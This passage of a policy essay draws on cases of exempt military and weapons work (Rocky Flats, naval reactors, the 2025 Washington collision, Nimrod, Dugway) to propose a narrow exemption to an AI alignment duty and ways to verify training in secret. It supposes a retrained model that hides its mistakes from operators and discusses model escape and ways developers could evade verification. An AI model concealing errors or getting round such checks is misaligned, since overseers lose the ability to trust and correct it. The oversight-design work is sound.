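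Judge Robert Taylor ruled against the department in April 1984. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), he held that the waste law applies to nuclear facilities wherever it is consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. He also found that Y-12 was discharging pollutants into water without permits.

The waste law soon led to a prosecution at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for bombs. Agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant on 6 June 1989. Rockwell International, which ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department had been paying Rockwell bonuses for good performance. In a separate case, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990, reported in Environmental Law Reporter), a court held that the waste law, which also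 applies to mixtures of hazardous and other waste, covered wastes stored at Rocky Flats.

In 1988 a congressional hearing revealed a company memorandum listing 30 significant incidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, going back to the 1950s. The public had never heard of most of them, and some senior officials in Washington said they hadn't either.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a five-member body outside the Energy Department. Its staff can enter the department's defense nuclear plants and read classified files. The board cannot fine anyone or stop work, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its recommendations and give reasons for any rejection. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also reports to the president.

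In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and sites, but Congress amended the law the next year to protect that access. The board has not prevented every accident. In 2014 a waste drum burst in an underground store in New Mexico, exposing about twenty workers to small doses of radiation and closing the site for nearly three years.

In April 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations at a uranium plant. That October, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allows states to fine federal sites for hazardous-waste offences. The president can still exempt a particular site, but only in the paramount interest of the United States and for one year at a time.

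The clean-up of Rocky Flats ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion. Federal auditors have estimated the Energy Department's remaining environmental liability at more than $500 billion, most of it from weapons work. The exemption didn't cause all of these costs, because making plutonium produces radioactive waste under any rules, and private companies also dumped chemicals in the 1950s. But for years after 1976, the department kept handling waste in ways that were illegal for a private company, which surely added to the costs.

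### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactors are also exempt from civilian licensing, and their safety record is excellent. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has operated reactors at sea since 1955 and reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By contrast, a licensed civilian reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led Naval Reactors until 1982, made it a very strict internal regulator. The office approves designs, trains and examines crews, and keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who report to headquarters instead of the local manager and can halt work. A crew that fails its reactor examination can lose permission to operate. Rickover joined the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear vessel.

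His successors serve eight-year terms, much longer than most senior military postings, so a director who approves a shortcut may well still be in the job when it fails. President Reagan set out this arrangement in an executive order in 1982, and Congress made it law two years later, so a navy secretary cannot abolish it.

Naval Reactors also submits reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for review, although it doesn't need the commission's approval. Congress's auditors examined its shore facilities in 1991 and found its safety practices adequate. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigators recommended Naval Reactors to NASA as a model.

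Although Naval Reactors designs the reactors it inspects, and so lacks independence in the usual sense, it is independent of the fleet commanders who want ships at sea and the contractors who want to finish on schedule. In practice, these are the people most likely to press for a shortcut.

Most of the evidence for the claim of "no reactor accident" comes from the Navy, and the claim leaves out the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed. The reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. The Navy had been inspecting the reactor's pipework more strictly than the seawater pipes. After the sinking, it created a certification programme for the hull and seawater systems, and it has not lost a submarine certified under that programme.

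Other armed forces ran reactors without civilian licences and did much worse. A small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators. In the Soviet navy, a reactor accident on the submarine K-19 killed at least eight men that same year, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people in 1985. Crews in all these services had strong personal reasons to want safe reactors, so the US Navy's success seems to come from how Rickover organised the work rather than from self-preservation.

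### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was exempt from a rule that requires aircraft near busy airports to broadcast their position, and it was not broadcasting.

The rule concerns a technology called ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its position, altitude and speed every second, and an aircraft with ADS-B In can receive those signals and show its pilots the traffic around them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out near busy airports since January 2020 but does not require ADS-B In.

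The exemption for certain military aircraft comes from a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon, which Congress wrote into law in the defence act for fiscal 2019, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The security argument is reasonable, because the signals are mostly unencrypted and anyone can follow them on a tracking app. But the flight that crashed was a pilot's annual evaluation, which the Pentagon considered sensitive because of its route and landing sites.

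**Did the exemption cause the collision?** The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated, concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute. The agency's chair explained why in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The controller could already see the helicopter on radar, and a broadcast would not have appreciably changed when the controller's collision alert sounded. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received the signal.

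The helicopter probably would not have broadcast its position even without the exemption. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast, although Army crews were not supposed to change modes in flight. The transponder still did not broadcast because someone had set it up incorrectly, probably when the Army installed it in April 2023. The Army missed the fault when it checked the transponder after installation, and it had no regular inspection that would have caught the fault later. Investigators found similar errors on several other helicopters in the battalion. If the law had required this helicopter to broadcast on every flight, someone might have noticed the fault during the 21 months before the collision.

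NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the crash mainly to causes other than the exemption, and it puts the FAA's decisions first. The FAA placed a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path that a helicopter at the permitted maximum of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. It also failed to review the route properly and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The controller was handling helicopters and aeroplanes at once. The Army had not made its pilots aware of the errors their altimeters could show, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit.

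Better receivers might have prevented the crash. In the NTSB's simulations, an ADS-B In system would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision. Their actual equipment gave one vague warning with about 19 seconds left. The helicopter's crew carried tablets that could have shown the jet 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots rarely looked at them on low flights and could not hear their alarms. The investigators found that better warnings could have given the crews time to act. Senator Ted Cruz goes further, saying that having both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out on Army aircraft would have saved 67 lives.

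The exemption may have done more harm in the years before the collision than on the night itself. From January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on the routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times, according to radar data. Military flights made up about 79 per cent of the helicopter tracks that investigators examined. Yet the Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data, and helicopter operators generally did not know when their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. Homendy notes that identifying such an aircraft months later is harder if it was not broadcasting.

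But the FAA, which had much more of this data than the Army, missed the danger too. Staff at the airport's control tower had proposed changing the helicopter routes, and the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. The FAA is a civilian regulator with no secrets to protect, and it failed at least as badly as the Army, which it had exempted.

The Army's own investigation, published in October 2026, found failures at every level of the system for keeping aircraft apart. Its lead investigator recommended that Army aircraft broadcast in the airspace around the busiest airports and carry receivers over large cities. The Army also inspected the transponder settings of all 3,585 of its helicopters.

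After the collision, the FAA and the Pentagon agreed that military aircraft around Washington would broadcast their position. Ryan reports in *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* that the NTSB then objected to a legislative provision that would allow waivers there. The NTSB pointed out in its letter that notifying Congress of a long waiver does not make the flights safe.

In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would repeal the 2019 exemption and let the FAA exempt only "sensitive government missions". The Pentagon initially supported the bill but withdrew its support the day before the House voted, citing cost and risks to operational security, according to FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

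In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had objected that the original version fell short of its recommendations, but accepted an amended one. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the bill would require military aircraft to carry collision-prevention technology by 2031, except for fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the committee's version would also require helicopters training near Washington to broadcast unless they had a waiver or were on a sensitive mission.

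Either bill might therefore have exempted the flight that crashed, since the Pentagon considered it sensitive. Who grants the exemptions matters more. Under the Senate bill the FAA would, so the Pentagon would at least have to persuade a regulator that an evaluation flight needed one.

On 17 November 2026 the two chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. Senator Maria Cantwell said they had not agreed on the military provisions, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. The military's duties were the main part of the bill still in dispute nearly two years after the collision.

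### Nimrod XV230

British military aircraft do not need approval from the Civil Aviation Authority, and the Ministry of Defence used to certify their safety itself. Where civilian law did not apply, the ministry's policy was to have standards at least as good, as far as reasonably practicable, but no outside body enforced this policy.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and in October 2009 he published *The Nimrod Review*, subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities". He concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct and ignited.

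The ministry had paid for a study that should have found this danger. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team prepared a "safety case", a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, a technology company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

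Haddon-Cave thought many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. There had been a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, when senior officials paid more attention to budgets than to airworthiness. Responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to say who should have grounded the aircraft.

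The Nimrod case is a warning against relying on documents as evidence of substitute oversight. The ministry had a written policy, a long technical report and an adviser with "independent" in its title, so the aircraft would have scored well on a check of whether these existed.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying, inspects the units that fly and maintain aircraft, and can restrict or withdraw its approvals. Named senior officers, called duty holders, became personally responsible for the risk to life in the flying they oversee, and must halt that flying if the risk is too high. In 2014, for example, the Royal Air Force stopped flying its air-cadet gliders because of doubts about their airworthiness.

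The authority remains inside the ministry, now as part of a wider Defence Safety Authority, so the defence secretary is ultimately in charge of both the inspectors and the forces they inspect. The number of accidents it has prevented is hard to measure because the number and types of aircraft have also changed. Still, the reform did not require the ministry to give its secrets to a civilian agency, as opponents of outside inspection often fear.

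### Live anthrax from Dugway

American rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover military laboratories. Under a 2002 act, a laboratory that holds live anthrax bacteria must register with the federal government, vet its staff and accept inspections, whether it belongs to a university or the Army. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspects most laboratories that work on human diseases.

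Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill the spores, and sent them to laboratories to develop and test detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. The Pentagon then tested 33 batches still in Dugway's stock and found live spores in 17. Over about a decade, suspect material had reached more than 190 laboratories, in all fifty states and nine foreign countries. About thirty people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody is known to have become ill.

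This continued for so long, even though the law covered the laboratory, because the rules applied only to live anthrax. Once Dugway classed a batch as dead, staff could send it by ordinary commercial delivery, and there was no federal standard for proving that it was dead. Dugway tested only a small part of each batch, so a few surviving spores could easily escape notice. The gap in the rules was much like the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

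The Pentagon's scientists found no single cause but pointed to weak methods for killing spores and checking the results. In January 2016, Army investigators described a complacent culture and recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable, including a brigadier general who had commanded Dugway.

In September 2015, Army Secretary John McHugh halted work with dangerous pathogens at nine Pentagon laboratories. In 2016, Congress's auditors identified 21 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill pathogens fully. One of the best known happened at the CDC in 2014. In 2017, the federal government began to require laboratories to use proven methods of killing pathogens and to keep records that the methods had worked. The rules rightly apply to civilian and military laboratories alike.

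### What separates the good record from the bad ones

| Case | Position in law | Main inspector beforehand | Result | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants | Self-regulation | Energy Department, which also set production targets | Widespread pollution; liability above $500 billion | Outside safety board; fines by states |
| Naval reactors | No civilian licence | Naval Reactors, separate from the fleet | No reactor accident, by the Navy's account | Arrangement made law in 1984 |
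| Military flights near Washington | No duty to broadcast on sensitive missions | FAA for the route, Army for its helicopters | 67 deaths; missing broadcast not a cause | Part of route closed; bill unfinished |
| Nimrod XV230 | No civilian approval | The ministry's own project team | 14 deaths | Military Aviation Authority; duty holders |
| Dugway | Covered, except for samples classed as dead | CDC and the Army | Live anthrax sent out; no known illness | Proven methods required for killing pathogens |

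Putting inspectors in a separate organisation is not enough to make them independent. QinetiQ was a separate company, but its customer was the team that wanted the safety case finished. The FAA is a separate agency, but it was under pressure to keep traffic moving at a crowded airport. Naval Reactors is part of the government body whose ships it regulates, yet it does better because the people who would complain about a delay don't control its director's career. Someone designing an inspectorate for exempt AI work should therefore find out who loses most from a delay and make sure the inspectors do not answer to them.

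Naval Reactors has the power to stop work and uses it, which gives crews and contractors a reason to prepare for inspections. The nuclear safety board lacks that power and depends on embarrassing the energy secretary, which works less well when the secretary doesn't mind criticism. But the power to stop work doesn't help an inspector who doesn't know about the danger. The FAA could have closed the helicopter route at any time, and the CDC had authority over Dugway's anthrax throughout.

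These cases differed in how clearly leaders were responsible for accidents. Rickover and his successors stayed in the job long enough to be blamed for their own mistakes. In the Nimrod case, so many people shared responsibility that Haddon-Cave had to work out afterwards who had failed, and the ministry responded by naming the responsible officers in advance. The Army identified those responsible at Dugway only after the samples had gone out.

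Getting warnings to people who can act on them may matter as much as the lessons usually drawn from these cases. Before each of the bad outcomes, someone knew of a relevant warning. A contractor had listed the Savannah River incidents, engineers had seen a duct burst on a Nimrod aircraft, pilots had reported dozens of close calls near Washington, and laboratories had found live pathogens in samples that were supposed to be dead. Those warnings either didn't reach anyone who could act on them or didn't persuade them to act. Exemptions make this worse when they also excuse an agency from reporting, as the Army's absence from the FAA's data programme suggests.

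The five cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often exempt work goes wrong. Disasters lead to inquiries and lawsuits, whereas an exempt programme that runs safely for thirty years may leave few documents. The Navy's reactors are well known partly because their record is unusual. There is also no clean comparison with what would have happened under civilian law. Three Mile Island, the FAA's helicopter route and the CDC's own anthrax accident show that there would still have been accidents.

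The lessons also apply only imperfectly to AI. A reactor inspector can X-ray a weld and compare the image with a standard, but an inspector of a frontier model may have no equivalent test for alignment. Without one, a good inspectorate would take longer to build.

The damage in all five cases was limited. The fires burned out, contaminated ground stayed mostly where it was, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. Governments could therefore investigate and write better rules before the next accident, and most of the reforms came about this way. If an AI model permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to investigate afterward, so an agency working on such models would need someone like Rickover to enforce safety before the first accident.

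## Writing a narrower exemption and checking compliance in secret

An inspector can enforce only the duties that still apply to exempt work, so legislators need to word the exemption before they choose an inspector. Governments give four reasons for exempting national-security work: the legislature has no power over it, it is secret, it is urgent, and other law already covers it. Each reason justifies some exemption, but usually a narrower one than legislators have written.

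### When the legislature lacks the power

The European Union has only the powers that its member states gave it, and a court may strike down a law that exceeds them. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Commission claimed a right to data about radioactive waste from a naval training reactor in Greenwich. The Court of Justice ruled against it because the Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy does not cover military uses. An EU law regulating how the French army trains its own models could fail for the same reason. US states have similarly limited power over federal agencies.

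When one legislature lacks the power to regulate national-security uses of AI, another usually has it. Each EU member state can regulate its own army and intelligence services, and several could agree on common duties by treaty. A lack of legal power is therefore no reason for a national parliament or the US Congress to grant an exemption.

The argument is also much weaker for private suppliers. REACH, the EU's main law on chemical safety, lets member states exempt particular substances in specific cases when defence requires it. Otherwise, a company that supplies an army has to follow REACH like any other company.

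The narrowest clause that satisfies this reason would exempt "a model that a member state's own defence or intelligence staff train and keep for their own use". Member states would need to pass parallel laws to cover those models, and the EU could not force them to do so.

### Secrecy

A published safety report can help an adversary. If an agency uses a model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, the model's test results may show which networks interest the agency and which attacks the model can't carry out. Alignment test results could also show an adversary how to confuse the model. Sometimes the model's existence is secret, and publishing any report would reveal it.

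These concerns are about who reads the report and don't make the safety work itself harmful. The US government has treated disclosure and safety separately at one of its most secret sites. In 1994, former workers at the Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51, sued over hazardous waste that they said staff had burned in open trenches. President Clinton's 1995 exemption covered only the disclosure of classified information about the base. The rules on handling waste still applied, and the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site.

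The workers lost anyway, because in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) a federal appeals court accepted that the evidence they needed was a state secret. A secrecy clause therefore needs to give someone with the right clearance access to the record and the power to act on what it shows. The clause could read: "A developer may withhold a safety record from the public if publication would harm national security, but must show the full record to cleared inspectors."

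### Speed against rivals

Suppose the alignment technique takes three months, a rival state is two months behind, and the agency wants its new model to protect the electricity grid. If the agency waited, it would lose its whole lead. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of losing such an advantage. The fear is reasonable, and ministers will probably ignore a law that doesn't take it into account.

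It does, however, justify a fairly short postponement. The agency can start using the model while a second team applies the technique to a copy. After three months the aligned version is ready, and the agency no longer has a reason to postpone compliance. A waiver therefore never needs to last much longer than compliance takes. The one-year waivers that NSPM-11 allows for its rule on AI suppliers would be about four times as long as necessary here.

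A short waiver can be dangerous, because a model needs much less than three months to escape. The official who grants it should have to explain why an older, aligned model would not be adequate, and should limit what the new model can access during the waiver. The clause might read: "The defence minister may postpone use of the technique in one named model for up to 90 days, with written reasons, interim safeguards and a report to the legislature."

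Renewals need a limit too. Clinton's exemption for Groom Lake lasted one year at a time, but presidents of both parties kept renewing it for decades. That did little harm where the exemption covered only disclosure, but a waiver of the safety work itself could become permanent through the same routine renewals.

### The law of armed conflict

International law already covers military AI, and part of that law applies before any fighting starts. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether using it would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. If domestic law added a second set of rules on targets, a commander could be unsure which set to follow.

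The reviewers ask whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, for instance by aiming it only at a military target. A weapon that nobody can control would fail that test. But a general-purpose model that writes software or summarises intercepted messages may never count as a weapon. If such a model escaped from a data centre in peacetime, halfway through training, the law of armed conflict would have governed very little of how its developers trained it.

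Cheverton argues that the law of armed conflict covers AI that armed forces use in operations. Outside operations, civil law can still settle questions such as contractual or criminal liability. By this distinction, training a model in a company's data centre is a civil matter.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and say that no binding standards govern how military AI is designed, validated or deployed. That is too strong for a country like Britain, whose defence ministry has binding internal orders, but it fairly describes international law. One of their examples shows a problem that a legal review could miss. A targeting system trained on varied terrain but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, even though the weapon and its lawful purpose are the same.

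This reason supports a clause of one line: "This law does not govern the choice of targets or the conduct of hostilities."

### Would outside checks cause delay or leaks?

Officials can accept all of this and still object to outside inspectors. Each additional person who reads the records might leak them, and a security clearance doesn't rule that out, since Edward Snowden had one when he copied the NSA's files. Collecting sensitive records in one office also creates a target for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Officials can also object that every approval takes time.

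The danger of leaks is a good argument against a central archive of safety reports, but a weaker one against having a dozen inspectors read the records at the laboratory without taking copies, as auditors may have to do under the Illinois law. A large classified project already employs hundreds or thousands of people with access to its secrets.

British intelligence agencies have worked with outside judges for years. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications generally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner approves it. To avoid delay in an urgent case, the minister can act first, and the commissioner must decide within three working days. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies. Court papers revealed in 2019 that it had found MI5's handling of some data "undoubtedly unlawful", a serious problem that it identified without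 publishing the agency's secrets.

Reviewing a frontier model would take weeks, compared with hours for a warrant. Inspectors can save much of that time by joining a project when training begins, so that they have already read much of the material by the time the agency wants the model. Some delay will remain, and the 90-day postponement is for cases in which it is intolerable.

### Drafting choices

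| Choice | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the use but not the training | The agency keeps its freedom to decide missions, and training shapes how the model behaves on all of them | The line blurs when an agency retrains a model that it is already using |
| Keep the contractor bound | Companies train the most capable models, and they gain nothing by moving work into defence contracts | Some suppliers may charge more or decline the work |
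| Require full assessment before civilian reuse | A hospital or police force cannot reconstruct how a secret model was trained | Useful tools reach civilians later, even in a disaster |
| Name the official who signs | Investigators know afterwards whose decision it was, and so does the official beforehand | A nervous official may refuse waivers that are justified |
| End the exemption on a fixed date | Legislators have to look at how officials used it, and the technique may be much faster by then | A deadlocked legislature may let a useful exemption lapse |

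If a drafter can secure only one of these, it should probably be the second. Public evidence suggests that companies build nearly all of the relevant models, so a duty that stays with the company covers most of the danger even if the rest of the exemption is badly written.

The fixed expiry date should apply to the exemption, not the whole law. If legislators do nothing by that date, agencies come under the ordinary duty, so those who want the exemption have to make the case for renewing it.

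### A model clause, tested on a government version

The following clause is for a national legislature that has adopted the alignment duty in the running example.

1. Every developer of a frontier model must use the alignment technique, whoever the developer is and whatever the model is for.
2. This law does not limit the missions for which defence and intelligence agencies may lawfully use a model.
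3. Anyone who retrains a frontier model must check that it is still aligned before using it or passing it on, and must repair any loss of alignment.
4. A government contract may restrict who sees a safety record. It may not cancel or weaken a safety duty.
5. Developers must show cleared inspectors every record that they withhold from the public.
6. The defence minister may personally postpone the duties in points 1 and 3 for one named model, for up to 90 days, if compliance would seriously harm national security and no compliant model would do. Within seven days the minister must send signed reasons and interim safeguards to the inspectors and to a legislative committee. Only the legislature may allow a second period.
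7. A model that was postponed under point 6, or that an agency has retrained, may not serve any civilian purpose until it meets every duty in this law.
8. Point 6 expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

Suppose a company used the technique to train a model that it sells to hospitals. An intelligence agency orders a version that refuses fewer requests and is trained further on classified reports. The agency can have fewer refusals, because point 2 does not restrict its missions. But the company has changed the model, so the company's cleared engineers must check the new version's alignment and show the results to the inspectors.

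Suppose the check finds that the new version of the model sometimes hides its mistakes from its operators. The repair will take ten weeks, but the agency says it needs the model in two because somebody is attacking the computers that run the country's ports. The minister signs a postponement and lets the model read the ports' data but not change anything. The repaired version arrives on day 70, which is 20 days before the postponement ends.

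A year later the agency's own engineers retrain the model. Under California's law probably nobody would have to assess the retrained model, but here "anyone" includes the agency, so the agency has to. If the police then ask for a copy, the agency has to bring the model up to the civilian standard first or refuse.

The clause has weaknesses. Point 3 would not require a new check if an agency made a model much more dangerous without retraining it, for example by giving it passwords and letting it act alone. A drafter could add "or substantially extends what it can do unsupervised", but people would then argue about what "substantially" means. An engineer could also train a smaller model to imitate the frontier model's answers, and that copy might fall below the computing threshold. A minister who wants a postponement can usually find serious harm to cite.

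Enforcement is also awkward because fining an agency mostly moves public money from one account to another. A legislature could instead forbid spending on any model that has neither passed inspection nor received a postponement. In the United States, officials who spend money despite such a ban also risk violating the Antideficiency Act.

### Inspectors and committees with clearances

The inspectors could sit outside the ministry, like the American nuclear safety board, or inside it, like Britain's Military Aviation Authority. An outside body is harder for a minister to silence, but an inside one can more easily get clearances and hire people who know the systems. In either case, the inspectors need the right to read training code, run their own tests, talk to engineers without a manager present, and stop a model from entering service.

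During the Biden administration, Just Security recommended that Congress create a body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without the quorum it needed for most formal business. A new inspectorate would therefore do better with full-time inspectors who could keep working when leadership seats are vacant.

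The American rules on covert action are a ready model for secret reporting. The president must approve each operation in a signed document and report it to the intelligence committees, though in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight leading members of Congress. Legislatures could require the same approval and reporting for postponements of an alignment duty.

But briefing so few people can be close to useless. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. A committee that receives alignment reports would need at least a few cleared specialists who can tell a good test from a bad one.

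### Confirming a training step without revealing the model

The most mature method of checking is to have people with security clearances read the code, but a ministry may not want even them to handle a model's weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm how a developer trained a model without showing the model to anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one approach, in which a developer keeps a log that a checker can replay. This approach could be adapted to check compliance with an alignment duty.

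1. Before training, the developer gives the inspector a hash of the training program and data. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, notes which data it has used since the last save, and hands over hashes of both.
3. The inspector picks some of the intervals between saves at random. A sealed computer on the developer's premises repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match.
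4. The inspector compares the hash of the finished model with the hash of the model in use.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run's intervals instead of the whole run. If the developer left the technique out of a tenth of the intervals, checking 30 at random would expose the omission with a probability of about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9^30). In a run of 1,000 intervals, that takes 3 per cent of the original computing. If the technique is a brief stage at the end of training, random checks could easily miss it, so the inspector should repeat that stage in full.

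*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experimental demonstration of this kind of check by Choi and colleagues in 2023, though the models were tiny by current standards. AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the sealed computer has to accept small mismatches, and a clever developer might hide cheating within them. A match shows that the developer ran the declared training, but not that the technique worked or that there is no second model in another building.

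Someone has to test the model to find out whether the technique worked. Special processors called trusted execution environments can run a test that the machine's owner can't see or alter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using them when a developer won't hand over its weights and an auditor won't hand over its test questions. The processor would also issue a certificate showing which model was tested.

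According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking compliance in secret is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated the weakness with an attack called TEE.fail, extracting secret keys from several makers' protected processors using physical access to a server and equipment that cost under $1,000. A ministry and its own inspectors could largely prevent such an attack by locking the server room and posting a guard they both trust, which two rival states could not do.

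Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip. They let one party prove mathematically, without revealing the inputs, that it carried out a computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that as of early 2025 the leading kind still required an enormous amount of extra computing and did not keep a model's architecture secret.

Other researchers are working on ways to detect hidden training, at least in buildings that inspectors know about. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in NVIDIA chips, some of which were secretly training a model while supposedly serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a recording device on the cable that connects a computing cluster to the outside world, so that a checker can later look for undeclared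 work. It is a schematic design for checking that the declared list of jobs is complete, and it does not address whether each job followed the rules.

The most ambitious idea is to build monitoring into the chip's housing. Under a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a second processor in a tamper-proof case would record what an AI chip does and erase its own secrets if anyone opened the case. It could confirm how much computing and even which training techniques a run used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a government could then show that a run met agreed requirements without revealing the model's size or exact test scores. That would suit an alignment duty very well, but manufacturers would first have to build the hardware and install it in a great many chips.

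For the next few years, then, a country could check its own ministries without waiting for new chips. It would rely on cleared people, hashes and replayed samples, with protected processors as a useful addition.

### Inspection between rival states

The main reason defence ministries give for wanting an exemption is that a domestic mandate does not bind foreign rivals. Governments have faced this problem before with chemical and nuclear weapons.

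The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers military sites. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including an army base. The host has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

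Most of this could work in a data centre. Inspectors could choose halls at random while the operator covered the screens, and a sealed computer could display only "yes" or "no" to show whether a training run used the technique. The chemical analysis is harder to imitate, because traces of nerve agent can stay in a building for years while an operator can delete a model in seconds.

The convention's record is mixed. Inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but no member is known to have used the right to a challenge inspection. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exemption the treaty had left out. In March 2018, about five months after inspectors confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, attackers whom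 Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in Salisbury.

The nuclear rules contain an explicit military exemption. Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on a standard text, INFCIRC/153, under which the agency checks that they don't divert nuclear material to bombs. Paragraph 14 of that text lets a state take material out of inspection for a military use it has not promised to avoid, which in practice means fuel for naval reactors.

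Paragraph 14 is narrower than most AI exemptions. The state must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to use the material in a nuclear explosive. They then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections stop. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no power to approve the military activity and learns no secrets about it.

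The danger is that naval fuel can be weapons-grade uranium, and a submarine may carry it for decades. By the mid-2020s no state had used paragraph 14, although Australia and Brazil had begun talks with the agency about nuclear-powered submarines.

The notice, the promise and the automatic return to inspection are all worth copying for AI. But models are harder to account for than a submarine's uranium, because a ministry can return a model and keep a copy. An AI version of paragraph 14 would have to require the alignment technique before the model left inspection, since nobody could be sure of retrieving every copy afterwards.

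### Treaty proposals and the US–China dialogue

Many international plans for AI exclude military projects. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whether countries regulate civilian AI properly, with trade restrictions on those that don't. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, such a scheme isn't designed to withstand a major state that tries to evade it. The UN General Assembly also limited its first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, to the "non-military domain".

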